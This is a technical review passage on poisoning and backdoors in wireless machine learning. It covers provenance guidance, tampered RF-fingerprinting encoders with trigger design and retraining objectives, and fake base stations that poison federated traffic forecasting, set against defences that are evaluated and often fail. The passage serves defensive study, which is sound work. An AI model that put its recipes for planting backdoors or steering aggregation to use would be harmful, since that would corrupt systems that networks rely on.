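In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from. The agencies include the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (NSA, 2025). NSA (2025) directs the advice especially at defence organisations, and the full text, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also published, extends it to operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance treats split-view and snapshot poisoning as practical threats. It repeats the 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia but omits the warning that blocking accounts would reduce it.

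Much of the advice concerns proof that data has not changed. Dataset makers should publish a hash of the raw data, and users should compute the hash again after downloading. If $x$ is the original file, $x'$ the downloaded one and $H$ the hash function, the user checks whether

$$H(x') = H(x)$$

With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so a match shows that the download is the file the publisher hashed.

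Checking a file against its published hash is useful only if the hash is genuine. An attacker who takes over a download page can replace both the file and the hash. To prevent this, the publisher can add a digital signature by signing the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The attacker would then need the secret key as well as control of the page, provided users already have the right public key. The guidance recommends that the publisher sign the original data and that anyone who revises it sign the new version.

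A research group could get part of this protection by printing the SHA-256 hash in the paper that introduces its dataset. Someone who later broke into the group's Google Drive could not change the hash in library copies of the paper. Adding the hash would take a few minutes for a dataset like WiSig.

Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the original file was free of poisoned data. If a contributor flipped labels before the publisher computed the hash, every later copy would still match it, and a signature would only show who released the poisoned file.

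Provenance records address part of that problem. The guidance recommends a signed log of where data came from and how it changed. People can add entries to the log but cannot delete any without being noticed. Such a log would help an investigator find who contributed bad labels and every model trained on them, but it does not stop a contributor from entering false data.

Models are harder to verify than datasets. Someone with WiSig's raw recordings and scripts can repeat the processing and compare the result, since the same conversion usually gives the same output. But Cesarano and Monperrus point out that two training runs on the same data generally produce different parameters. A matching hash therefore cannot confirm a supplier's account of how it trained a model. Records of origin are also incomplete for models that combine data and earlier models from several organisations.

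The guidance relies on suppliers to fill this gap. It advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. A certificate gives the supplier a reason to check the data or model and makes it clear who is responsible. But it covers only known compromised data, so a supplier could honestly certify a model with a backdoor that nobody has found.

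Later evidence casts doubt on the Australian Cyber Security Centre text's recommendation to add more clean data so that the good examples outnumber the poisoned ones and the model "forgets" them. Five months after that text, Souly and colleagues found that mixing in up to 100 times as much clean data made little difference to the attack. Training on clean data after the poisoned data weakened one of their backdoors, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three stages of such training. Clean data may still help against an attacker who only wants to lower a model's accuracy, where each false example conflicts with the true ones.

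Developers who use synthetic radio data can avoid trusting the host by generating the data themselves. DeepSig links to the software that generated the 2016 signals, so a developer can read the program, which is far shorter than the data and much easier to inspect, and use it to produce a new dataset. Real recordings can't be regenerated this way, so checking their labels takes independent measurements, as it does for radio maps.

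## A tampered pre-trained model for identifying radio devices

A backdoor in a downloaded model can affect systems the attacker has never seen. The clearest demonstration in radio involves RF fingerprinting, which recognises a transmitter by small flaws in its hardware. Two Wi-Fi cards of the same make always differ slightly. One card's oscillator may run a little fast, and another's amplifier may distort strong signals more. The cards still work, but these flaws leave traces in every signal they send.

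A network can use these traces as an extra identity check. Anyone can program a device to announce another device's address, but copying its analogue circuits is much harder. Developers usually train the model on preambles, the fixed openings of packets, so the differences it sees come from the hardware and the radio channel, not from the message.

### Why developers start from a pre-trained model

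Training a fingerprinting model from scratch requires many recordings labelled with the right device. Somebody has to record each device and note which one was transmitting, as UCLA did for WiSig. These recordings may also be of little use elsewhere, because the channel also changes the signal, so a model trained in one room can fail in another. Unlabelled recordings are far easier to get, since a receiver left running will collect them.

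Self-supervised learning trains a network on such unlabelled recordings. In one form, the developer hides part of a signal and trains the network to fill it in. In another, called contrastive learning, the developer makes two altered copies of each signal and trains the network to give both copies similar outputs. For copies $i$ and $j$ of the same signal, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

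where $z_i$ is the network's output for copy $i$, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how alike two outputs are, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss is small when two copies of one signal resemble each other more than they resemble copies of other signals. Nobody has to know which device sent any of them.

The trained network, called an encoder, turns a signal $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, its output representation. To recognise a particular set of devices, a developer then trains a small classifier $g$ on the representations of a few labelled recordings, and the system outputs $g(f(x))$. Developers who want to recognise quite different devices can share one encoder and each add their own classifier.

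### Retraining a clean encoder

In 2025, *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* presented an attack on this arrangement. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Threat*, extended the work with another defence and a test of device positions. The attacker downloads a clean encoder, retrains it to add a backdoor, and republishes it as an improved version. The attacker never sees the victim's recordings or labels and has no influence on the victim's training. This is model poisoning, and the victim's data stays clean.

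The attacker needs signals for the retraining, but they can be unlabelled recordings of other devices from a public dataset. In the experiments, this substitute set was a fifth of the size of the original training data, and the attacker added triggers to 10% of it. Four of the eight triggers were short bursts of random noise, and the other four were the same bursts with their signs reversed. Each trigger had roughly 0.6% of the signal's power, which made it about 22 dB weaker.

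For each trigger $t_j$, the attacker picks a target representation $e_j$ and then looks for new encoder parameters $\theta'$ that minimise

$$\sum_{x \in D_c} \bigl\| f_{\theta'}(x) - f_{\theta}(x) \bigr\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{x \in D_p} \bigl\| f_{\theta'}(x + t_j) - e_j \bigr\|^2$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the clean encoder, $D_c$ is the set of signals left unmodified, and $D_p$ is the set of signals that receive a trigger. The left-hand sum keeps the representations of unmodified signals unchanged. The right-hand sum pulls the representation of every signal with trigger $j$ towards $e_j$, regardless of which device sent it.

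The attacker cannot know which representations the victim's classifier will assign to which device, so the targets should lie far apart and in different directions. Zhao and colleagues used a list of zeros, a list of ones, and cosine waves of various frequencies and sizes, some reversed, as targets. When they shrank the targets to a hundredth of their normal size, different triggers tended to lead to the same device.

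### Why unseen classifiers inherit the backdoor

The classifier receives only the encoder's representation of a signal. Suppose a representation has two numbers, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the tampered encoder turns every signal with a certain trigger into (0, 1). One company's classifier gives device A the score $r_1$ and device B the score $r_2$. For a signal with the trigger, these scores are 0 and 1, so it identifies the device as B. Another company's classifier, built for different devices, scores C as $2r_1 + r_2$ and D as $r_1 - r_2$. These scores are 1 and −1, so it identifies the device as C. Each classifier gives one fixed answer for every signal with the trigger, though the attacker chose neither answer.

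Training the classifier on clean data does not prevent this, because clean signals still have normal representations, so nothing looks wrong. Zhao and colleagues' plots of signals from six devices in two datasets help explain why a backdoor planted with one set of recordings can work on another. The raw I/Q samples fell into separate groups by dataset, but after encoding, the two datasets occupied the same region, so a change to the way the encoder uses that region would affect both.

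The same reasoning limits the attack's success rate. If $N$ devices are equally common, a classifier that gives the same answer for every triggered signal is right for $1/N$ of them and wrong for the rest. With ten devices, the attacker can therefore expect at most 90% wrong answers, which is also the error rate of random guessing. An attack success rate of 90% means that the classifier can no longer tell which device sent a triggered signal.

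The idea of a backdoor that passes through an encoder comes from image models. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) assumes an attacker who knows the victim's task and wants images to get a particular label, such as "stop sign". The attacker finds a photo of a stop sign and retrains the encoder so that any image with the trigger, a white square in the corner, gets a representation like the photo's. Classifiers built on the encoder then label the triggered image as they would label the photo. The attack succeeded at least about 99% of the time on encoders published by Google and OpenAI.

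BadEncoder's success depends heavily on the reference photo. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with one photo of a truck, but only 0.2% of the time with another, which the victim's classifier did not recognise as a truck. Using three photos together gave a success rate of 99.2%. The radio attack needs no reference signal because it uses fixed targets, an approach that Zhao and colleagues credit to earlier work on language models. However, the attacker cannot choose which device the classifier will name.

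### Results on Wi-Fi and LoRa

Zhao and colleagues tested five encoders that take I/Q samples and four that take a picture of frequency over time. They used three Wi-Fi datasets and two from LoRa, a long-range radio system for low-power sensors. Each range below covers all nine encoders. "Fixed-answer ceiling" is $1 - 1/N$.

| Dataset | Radio | Devices | Clean accuracy after tampering | Attack success (any wrong device) | Fixed-answer ceiling | Devices reached by eight triggers |
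|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | Wi-Fi | 16 | 56–97% | 91–94% | 94% | 2–8 |
| WiSig | Wi-Fi | 130 | 79–99% | 90–99% | 99% | 5–8 |
| CORES | Wi-Fi | 58 | 95–100% | 87–97% | 98% | 3–8 |
| NetSTAR | LoRa | 10 | 72–97% | 73–90% | 90% | 3–7 |
| The researchers' own | LoRa | 10 | 58–91% | 89–91% | 90% | 3–5 |

Many of the results are at or near the maximum, so a figure such as 90% understates how completely the attack worked. But the measure counts every wrong answer, and some of these classifiers were often wrong even without the attack. The weakest one on the researchers' own recordings misidentified 42% of clean signals. When the researchers added the triggers to signals but used a clean encoder, accuracy fell by only 0.02% to 5.75%, so the backdoor accounts for most of the damage.

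A victim would have trouble noticing the tampering from ordinary accuracy. In 22 of the 45 combinations of encoder and dataset, the tampered encoder was at least as accurate as the clean one. In 12, it was less accurate by one percentage point or more, and the largest loss was 5.5 points. The victim would need the clean encoder for comparison to notice even that loss.

This attack is better suited to disrupting identification than to impersonating a chosen device. Eight triggers could make the classifier output at most eight different devices, or 6% of those in WiSig. An attacker who could see the system's outputs might try each trigger in turn and keep a useful one. But the classifiers in these tests always had to pick a known device, while a real access check should also be able to return "unknown".

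An attacker with their own transmitter could send the trigger along with the preamble, so both would pass through the same channel, but the trigger would still have to work after doing so. Zhao and colleagues recorded five LoRa devices at three positions in an office of roughly 4 by 5 metres. The attack worked at all three positions but was weaker at the closest, where the signals were clearest. They describe moving the devices but not transmitting the triggers over the air.

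### What survived the defences

Two of the tested defences look for suspicious inputs. When the triggers were present, the share of signals flagged by an isolation forest, which searches for outliers, changed by between −4.7 and +6.4 percentage points. STRIP, which had already failed against hidden triggers in modulation classifiers, was no more effective. The average entropy it measured differed by no more than about 0.05 between clean and tampered encoders.

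The outlier test gave one result per dataset, the same for all nine encoders, so it evidently examined the signals and not their representations, where this attack should be easiest to see. Signals from unrelated devices have nearly the same representation once they carry the trigger, and a defender could search for a weak pattern that has this effect. DECREE, which Zhao and colleagues did not try, does something similar for image encoders by searching for a pattern that gives pairs of images similar representations. Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) report in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* that DECREE can tell tampered encoders from clean ones.

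Inspecting a model can also fail to reveal tampering. Jia and colleagues trained a detector on 200 clean and 200 tampered encoders, but it classified only 52% of new encoders correctly. Neural Cleanse, applied to the finished classifiers, gave anomaly indices of 1.25 to 1.94, all below its detection threshold of 2.

The evidence on fine-tuning conflicts. Zhao and colleagues retrained parts of four of their encoders on clean data, and the attack kept working in most cases. Success dropped slightly for one small encoder after they had updated 60% of its parameters. Han and colleagues, who used 2,000 clean images to repair encoders attacked with BadEncoder, had much better results:

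| Treatment of the image encoder | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 97.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 68.2% | 17.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 69.6% | 21.0% |
| Unlearning the pattern that DECREE found | 68.7% | 78.1% |
| MIMIC, Han and colleagues' own method | 76.8% | 8.1% |

These are averages over six combinations of training data and task. The results may conflict partly because the two teams counted successful attacks differently. Han and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the image received the attacker's chosen label, so any other wrong label counted as a failed attack. In the radio study, identification as any wrong device counted as a success. Han and colleagues also had a clean sample of the data that originally trained the encoder, whereas the radio defenders had only clean recordings of their own devices. A victim who downloads an encoder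 is more likely to be in the radio defenders' position, so the radio result is the safer guide.

Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data, on the theory that the backdoor uses them, and then fine-tunes the remaining network. Zhao and colleagues did not test it because it can lower accuracy. That is a weak reason, because pruning lowered accuracy slightly less than fine-tuning alone in the image results. It is not known whether fine-pruning would remove this backdoor.

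They did test a form of distillation, in which the defender fine-tunes the tampered encoder on clean signals to make a "teacher", then trains the tampered encoder to imitate the teacher. On CORES, this cut one encoder's attack success from 94% to 11% and kept clean accuracy above 99%. Attack success fell below 50% in 13 of the 45 combinations. Eleven of those were on WiSig and CORES, the two datasets with the most recordings, so the amount of clean data may matter. On ORACLE and NetSTAR, attack success never fell below 66%. About a third of the encoders also lost accuracy, and the worst fell from 91% to 51%.

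MIMIC, a more radical kind of distillation, starts the imitating network from random parameters, so none of the tampered encoder's parameters carry over directly. Even so, a network that only copied the tampered encoder's outputs on clean images, without MIMIC's other steps, had an attack success rate of 69%. MIMIC lowers the rate by also comparing the two networks layer by layer, giving most weight to the layers that hold the most useful information about clean images. MIMIC would be worth testing on radio encoders.

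### What follows for wireless foundation models

A fingerprinting encoder serves one kind of task, but researchers now want wireless foundation models that would serve many. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Wireless large AI model*: a model trained to estimate the channel cannot steer a beam, and each separate model needs costly retraining when conditions change. The telecom industry body ATIS makes a similar argument in *Reimagining Wireless Intelligence*, noting that models for modulation recognition and interference detection share no knowledge.

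Developers of a foundation model train one large network, called the backbone, and adapt it to each task. *Foundation Models for Wireless Communications* (2026) describes a design in which the backbone stays frozen and small models plug into it. This design saves computation, but it would also pass on any backdoor in the backbone unchanged.

Khan, Al Sbeihi and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks*, warn that a weakness in a shared backbone can spread to communication, sensing, positioning and network management at once, and that poisoned pre-training data could have the same effect. *Multi-Modal Data-Enhanced Foundation Models for Prediction and Control in Wireless Networks* (2026) adds that models with billions of parameters have spare capacity where a backdoor can be hidden. Bui and colleagues describe how particular words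 or signals would activate backdoors in large telecom models that combine network data with users' requests. These warnings are not based on experiments, and nobody appears to have published a direct attack on a wireless foundation model.

The encoders in the fingerprinting study are similar in some respects to the one in *Radio-FM* (2026), which was trained on 15 radio datasets and is reused, either frozen or fine-tuned, to identify transmitters, modulations, waveforms and wireless technologies. The smallest version of *Radio-FM* has an encoder of 2.24 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors in encoders of up to 2.3 million parameters, so they have already shown the attack at that size and on one of the same tasks, identifying transmitters. Their larger encoders also held more triggers without losing effectiveness than their smallest, which had 0.6 million parameters. This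 fits the argument about spare capacity, although all of these encoders are far smaller than models with billions of parameters.

Research on audio models provides the best evidence that one backdoor can affect many tasks. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, attacked two leading audio models without access to their original training data. The backdoor survived fine-tuning and disrupted nine different tasks. One of its four triggers was a background siren, which worked without precise timing and also when played aloud. A radio trigger that didn't need precise timing would be a serious problem, since bad timing defeated the attack on semantic communication. In radio, Salmi and Bogucka cite a study of a backdoor that transfers between modulation classification and fingerprinting.

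Wireless tasks would probably inherit the backdoor less uniformly than the audio ones. *Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the correct answer in beam selection depends on the antennas and on the codebook, the network's list of available beams. The same false representation could lead to a harmless beam in one network and a useless one in another. An attacker who only wants to cause damage could accept that inconsistency. The backdoor would also be weaker in a system whose final stage receives other information besides the backbone's output.

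### Trusted sources and home-made encoders

Jia and colleagues state that their attack works only if the victim takes an encoder from an untrusted source. Checking the original developer's signature would catch altered copies republished by an attacker, but not an encoder that the developer had trained on poisoned data. Khan and colleagues list RadioML among the public datasets for wireless foundation models, and its download pages offer no hash.

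Testing the encoder when it arrives may not be enough either. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, a backdoor in a backbone model that becomes active only after someone adapts the model to a task. A buyer should therefore repeat the tests on the finished system. Fine-tuning on the buyer's own clean data is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models* found that encoders of program code could still pass one on after such fine-tuning.

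For fingerprinting, a developer could train an encoder instead of downloading one. Zhao and colleagues argue that people download encoders because large ones are expensive to train, but they trained their own for the experiments. An encoder with 2.3 million parameters takes up about 9 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, and a modest laboratory could train one that size. It could also train the two smallest versions of Radio-FM, which have 2.4 and 6.8 million parameters in total. Collecting enough unlabelled recordings is harder. A developer who used public recordings would again have to trust data from others, and even a company's own receiver picks up whatever others transmit nearby.

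Few operators could do the same for a backbone with billions of parameters, so most will depend on a supplier. The defences tested so far do not reliably clean a tampered model. It is more practical to limit the harm a wrong identification can cause. If a device must also prove its identity with a cryptographic key, a trigger that defeats the fingerprint check will not by itself get the device into the network.

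## Fake base stations in federated traffic forecasting

A tampered encoder is already corrupt when the victim downloads it. Federated learning lets an attacker interfere earlier, during training, because the server accepts contributions from many participants, called clients, in every round. One proposed use of federated learning in mobile networks is traffic forecasting, with base stations as the clients.

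### Training a shared forecaster

An operator that knows how much data a cell will carry in the next interval can assign capacity before the cell becomes congested. Longer-term forecasts help it decide where to upgrade. The traffic histories used for these forecasts are spread over many base stations, and federated learning lets the stations train one forecasting model without sending their histories anywhere.

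Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, describe how such a system works. Each station's model predicts the next interval's traffic from the most recent intervals and from earlier points in the daily cycle. In round $t$, the server sends the current global model $\theta^t$ to all $n$ stations. Station $i$ trains it further on its own history and returns the result, $\theta_i^t$. The server then merges the returned models, most simply by federated averaging:

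$$\theta^{t+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i^t$$

The average becomes the global model for the next round. Some versions give more weight to clients with more data, so a hostile client can also exaggerate how much it has.

The server receives only lists of model parameters. If one station's list differs from the others, the station may have unusual traffic because it is next to a stadium, or it may be sending false parameters. The server has no traffic records that would show which. A hostile client needs no traffic history, because it can send any list of numbers of the right length.

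### How a fake station steers the model

In Zhang and colleagues' Fake Traffic Injection attack, the attacker adds fake base stations to the training. They do not need to serve any phones, because only the server has to accept them as real. Despite the name, the fake stations send false model parameters rather than false traffic records, so the attack is model poisoning.

A fake station knows the initial global model and the current one, which the server sends to every participant. It does not know the real stations' data or models, or the rule that the server uses to merge them. The attacker picks a bad model $\hat\theta$ as a target, and each fake station sends

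$$\theta_i^t = \theta^t + \eta\,(\hat\theta - \theta^t)$$

With $\eta = 1$, the fake station sends the target model itself. A larger $\eta$ makes it overshoot the target, to offset the honest stations' models in the average. Zhang and colleagues start with $\eta = 10$ and adjust it by checking whether the false model has moved further from the global one. Since a larger $\eta$ always moves it further, this procedure just raises $\eta$ towards 20.

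Suppose a model has one parameter, currently 1, and the attackers' target is 0. With $\eta = 20$, each fake station sends −19. If a fifth of the stations are fake and the honest ones return the parameter unchanged, the average is −3, which overshoots the target. The fake stations then push in the other direction, and the next two averages are 9 and −27. Honest stations would actually pull the parameter back a little in each round, but the calculation shows how averaging can make the model diverge instead of settling at the target.

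### Mean, median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation rules limit how far false updates can move the global model. The problem resembles that of a fusion centre with Byzantine sensors, except that each client sends thousands or millions of numbers. Suppose ten clients send these values for one parameter:

−20, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2

- The mean is −1.1, so one client has reversed the parameter's sign.
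- The coordinate median is 1.0. The server takes the median of each parameter separately, so the merged model may be one that no client sent.
- The trimmed mean, which here leaves out −20 and 1.2, is 0.975.
- Krum adds up the distances from each client's whole model to the others and adopts the model with the smallest total. Here it picks a client that sent 1.0.

Krum uses one client's model and ignores the rest, so it wastes most of the honest clients' training. If it picks a hostile client's model, that model becomes the global model.

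A fifth rule, FLTrust, requires the server to have a small trusted dataset. The server trains on this data and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own.

### Results on Milan's traffic

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on records from Telecom Italia, which divide Milan into 10,000 squares about 235 metres wide. They treated each square as the area of one base station, picked 100 at random, and mainly used the internet traffic data. The table gives the average absolute forecast error when 20% of the stations are hostile. The researchers capped errors at 100. In the "exaggerated updates" attack, fake stations send greatly enlarged updates that point towards the initial model. In the "hijacked stations" attack, the attacker controls real stations and reverses the direction of earlier global updates.

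| Aggregation rule | No attack | Exaggerated updates | Hijacked stations | Fake Traffic Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.211 | 100 or more | 0.698 | 100 or more |
| Median | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.217 | 100 or more |
| Trimmed mean | 0.211 | 0.212 | 0.239 | 100 or more |
| Krum | 0.221 | 100 or more | 0.225 | 100 or more |
| FLTrust | 0.242 | 100 or more | 3.182 | 100 or more |
| GLID, the researchers' defence | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.212 | 72.4 |

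The error depended heavily on the share of fake stations. Under median aggregation, Fake Traffic Injection raised it to only 0.229 with 5% fake stations and 0.258 with 10%, but to at least 100 with 20%. With 30%, several cruder attacks also defeated the median. The strength of the attack mattered too. With $\eta = 1$, the error under the median was 0.501, a little more than twice the normal error.

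The median's failure at 20% is surprising. As long as fewer than half of the values are false, the median of each parameter lies within the range of the honest values, so the fake base stations cannot distort the model much in a single round. The damage must have built up over many rounds, each starting from a slightly worse model.

GLID, short for global-local inconsistency detection, examines each parameter separately. It discards values more than three standard deviations from the mean, then averages the rest, giving less weight to those further from the mean. The weakness is that the false values also affect the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose the honest stations all send 0 and a share $p$ of the stations send the same large value $v$. The mean is $pv$ and the standard deviation is $v\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the false values lie

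$$\frac{(1-p)\,v}{v\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations from the mean. With 20% fakes, this is 2, however large $v$ is, so GLID discards none of them. It can discard them only if they make up less than 10% of the stations. The weighting still helps, because it cuts the fakes' share of the average from 20% to about 6%. The researchers also tried cutting off values at fixed percentiles, but the best setting left an error of 71.3.

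The exact size of these errors is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27.5 for GLID under their attack, alongside the mean absolute error of 72.4. The mean squared error of a set of forecasts cannot be smaller than the square of their mean absolute error, and 72.4 squared is more than 5,200. At least one of the figures must therefore be wrong, unless the researchers calculated them on different scales. The results are still evidence that the attack defeats these rules, but they are not evidence of how well GLID limits the damage.

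It is also unclear how an attacker would get the fake stations accepted. Zhang and colleagues argue that emulators make fake stations cheap to create, but the emulators they cite imitate Android phones, not base stations. An operator has a list of its own base stations and can require each one to prove its identity before it joins the training. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) make the same objection to fake clients in general in *XFED*. The attack is more plausible if the operator lets other people's equipment take part, such as small cells in customers' buildings.

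### Hostile updates that look honest

An attacker can also shift the result without sending extreme values. Suppose seven honest clients send 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, whose mean and median are both 1.0. Three hostile clients each send 0.5, which is inside the honest range. The median of all ten values falls to 0.7, and the trimmed mean, which leaves out the two highest and two lowest values, falls to about 0.77. The plain mean stays closest to 1.0, at 0.85. No test for outliers would single out the hostile clients, because one honest client sent an even lower value.

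An attacker can shift the median further when the honest clients differ more. If the honest values ran only from 0.94 to 1.06, the same trick with three values of 0.95 would lower the median to 0.97. Base stations differ a great deal, because office and residential districts are busy at different hours. *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025), which studied federated control of when cells should sleep, gives such differences between local models as a reason attacks are hard to detect. A strict filter may discard the station beside a stadium, whose data the forecaster most needs in order to learn about match days.

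Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, measured the effect of such restrained attacks on image classifiers. Two of their 20 clients were hostile. In an attack called Little Is Enough, hostile clients make small changes against the direction of the average honest update. In Min-Max, they do as much damage as they can while staying within a set distance of the honest updates. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories:

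| Aggregation rule | No attack | Little Is Enough | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 82% | 37% | 43% |
| Median | 62% | 32% | 33% |
| Trimmed mean | 81% | 36% | 38% |
| Krum | 73% | 73% | 71% |
| FLTrust | 81% | 56% | 53% |
| EnCAgg | 82% | 81% | 81% |

The median and the trimmed mean did slightly worse than the plain mean under attack, as in the example with three hostile clients. Krum withstood the attack, but it worsened results by 9 percentage points when there was no attack, and the median worsened them by 20. An operator would have to accept such a loss in every round to guard against an attack that might never happen.

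EnCAgg, the researchers' own defence, reduces each update to two numbers that capture the largest differences between clients, then looks for clusters. It uses a few clients known to be honest to identify which cluster to keep, so it does not need an honest majority. Its accuracy stayed above 80% with 60% of the clients hostile. An operator could provide known honest clients more easily than most, by using some of its own well-guarded stations.

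Hostile clients can also do damage without coordinating. In Mouri and colleagues' attack, each hijacked client works alone. It measures how much the global model changes between rounds, uses this to estimate how much honest models differ from one another, and moves its update about that far in a harmful direction. When 20% of the 50 clients were hostile, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 26 percentage points under the median and 51 under the trimmed mean. It fell by 22 under Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that combines several clients' models, and by 9 under FLTrust.

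The evidence on trusted data is therefore mixed. FLTrust was the best defence against Mouri and colleagues' attack, but it lost about 25 points in the EnCAgg tests and failed completely on the Milan data. Mouri and colleagues also object that a server with its own dataset violates the basic federated learning principle that the server holds no client data. This objection is weaker for an operator that can record traffic at its own stations. *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an outside organisation hold the trusted data and audit the updates for the server, but the operator would then have to trust that organisation's data instead of its own.

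### Flipped labels and altered features

A hostile client that only poisons its own training data has less freedom than one that makes up its model parameters. Mouri and colleagues note that earlier studies found data poisoning much less effective than model poisoning at lowering a federated model's accuracy.

Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, compared two kinds of data poisoning in models that classify network connections as harmless or malicious. They used two public datasets, CIC and UNSW, each with about a million records, and poisoned the data of one of two clients. They either flipped some labels or changed the values of the feature that most influenced the model's decisions. They concluded that flipped labels are easy to notice because accuracy collapses, while altered features are dangerous because accuracy stays high.

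The full results do not support that conclusion. The clean model's accuracy on CIC was 97%, and the poisoned models' accuracy was as follows:

| Share of the client's data altered | Flipped labels | Altered features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 96% |
| 2% | 5% | 27% |
| 3% | 97% | 5% |
| 4% | 95% | 86% |
| 20% | 13% | 74% |
| 25% | 92% | 97% |

If flipping 1% of the labels destroyed the model, we would expect flipping 3% to harm it too, but it did not. A classifier with two possible answers and 4% accuracy is also still informative, because reversing its answers would make it right 96% of the time. The models were probably barely trained, since their training loss without an attack was 0.64, close to the 0.69 of a model that gives both answers a 50% probability. Each run also used a randomly chosen learning rate, which sets how large the training steps are. Small differences between runs could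 therefore switch most of the answers from one class to the other.

The attack success rates are not useful here. For flipped labels, Nowroozi and colleagues measured success as accuracy on test data with every label reversed, which is the share of wrong answers. For altered features, the success rate almost equals the accuracy in every reported case, including the failures. It appears to be the model's accuracy on altered test data, so a high value would mean the model had resisted the change.

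The general idea may still be right, as the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also states that wrong labels are usually easier to detect than poisoned data with correct labels. A traffic forecaster, however, has no class labels to flip. Its "label" is the next interval's traffic, so a poisoner would alter the recorded amounts.

A larger experiment with flipped labels gave much steadier results. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025) simulated 94 vehicles that learn to recognise a flood of malicious safety messages. Each vehicle averages its model with its neighbours' models, without a server. Average accuracy was 80% without poisoning. It fell to 74% when 25 vehicles had all their labels flipped, to 66% with 47 vehicles and to 53% with 70, which is close to guessing. Vehicles that trained alone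 on clean data reached 68%, so sharing models was slightly worse than training alone when half the fleet was poisoned.

Even the 25-vehicle case is a strong attack, because more than a quarter of the vehicles had only wrong labels and the researchers chose to poison those whose own data had given the best models. Plain averaging lost 6 percentage points. On the Milan data, a smaller share of fake stations made the averaged forecaster useless, because they could send any parameters.

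### When the server receives only a sum

All the robust rules so far compare individual updates. In over-the-air federated learning, the server never receives them. Normally each device needs its own time slot or frequency to send its update, so a thousand devices need a thousand times the capacity of one. In the over-the-air version, they all transmit at once on the same frequencies, with the strength of each signal representing the value of a parameter. Radio signals that arrive together add up, so the channel does the server's addition. For one parameter, the server receives

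$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k\, b_k\, g_k + z$$

where $g_k$ is the update from device $k$, $h_k$ is the effect of the channel on its signal, and $z$ is noise. Each device estimates its channel and sets $b_k = c/h_k$, with the same constant $c$ for all, so the server receives $c\sum g_k + z$. Devices with a very weak channel sit out the round.

In the earlier example of nine clients near 1 and one at −20, the server would learn only that the sum is about −11. It could divide by ten to get the mean, but it could not compute the median, because ten honest clients each sending −1.1 would produce the same sum. The method saves capacity and protects privacy by hiding each device's update from the server, but it also hides malicious updates.

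One remedy is to divide the devices into groups that transmit in separate slots, so that the server receives one sum per group and can discard suspicious groups. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture*, point out that earlier schemes formed the groups at random, so a few hostile devices could spoil most of them. Their simulations used 40 devices, 6 of them hostile. If a server divided these devices at random into five groups of eight, each group would have only a 24% chance of containing no hostile device. With two groups of 20, the chance that at least one group contains no hostile device is about 2%.

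Yao and colleagues' defence, FedSAC, tries to group the hostile devices together. The server holds a small clean dataset and rejects any group whose summed update points in a different direction from the server's own. Accepting a group raises its devices' reputations, and rejecting it lowers them. After some rounds, the server treats the devices with the lowest reputations as hostile, gives them no weight and groups them with one another. This requires an estimate of how many devices are hostile.

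Compared with random grouping, FedSAC improved accuracy on handwritten digits by about 4.5% when hostile devices reversed the direction of the honest updates. On CIFAR-10, it improved accuracy by 5.9% to 7.1%, depending on the attack, and reached the same accuracy in less than half as many rounds. It worked best with two groups, whereas random grouping needed five. Fewer groups are better for the network because each extra group takes up another slot, which reduces the saving from over-the-air learning.

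Those attacks were meant to lower accuracy. In *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems*, Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead tested FedSAC against backdoors, with 6 of the 20 clients hostile. The hostile updates were designed to resemble honest ones in size or direction, or to change only a few parameters. Between 77% and 97% of triggered images still received the attacker's label. Because a backdoor changes the model's behaviour on few inputs, the sum of a group's updates can point in the right direction and still contain a backdoor.

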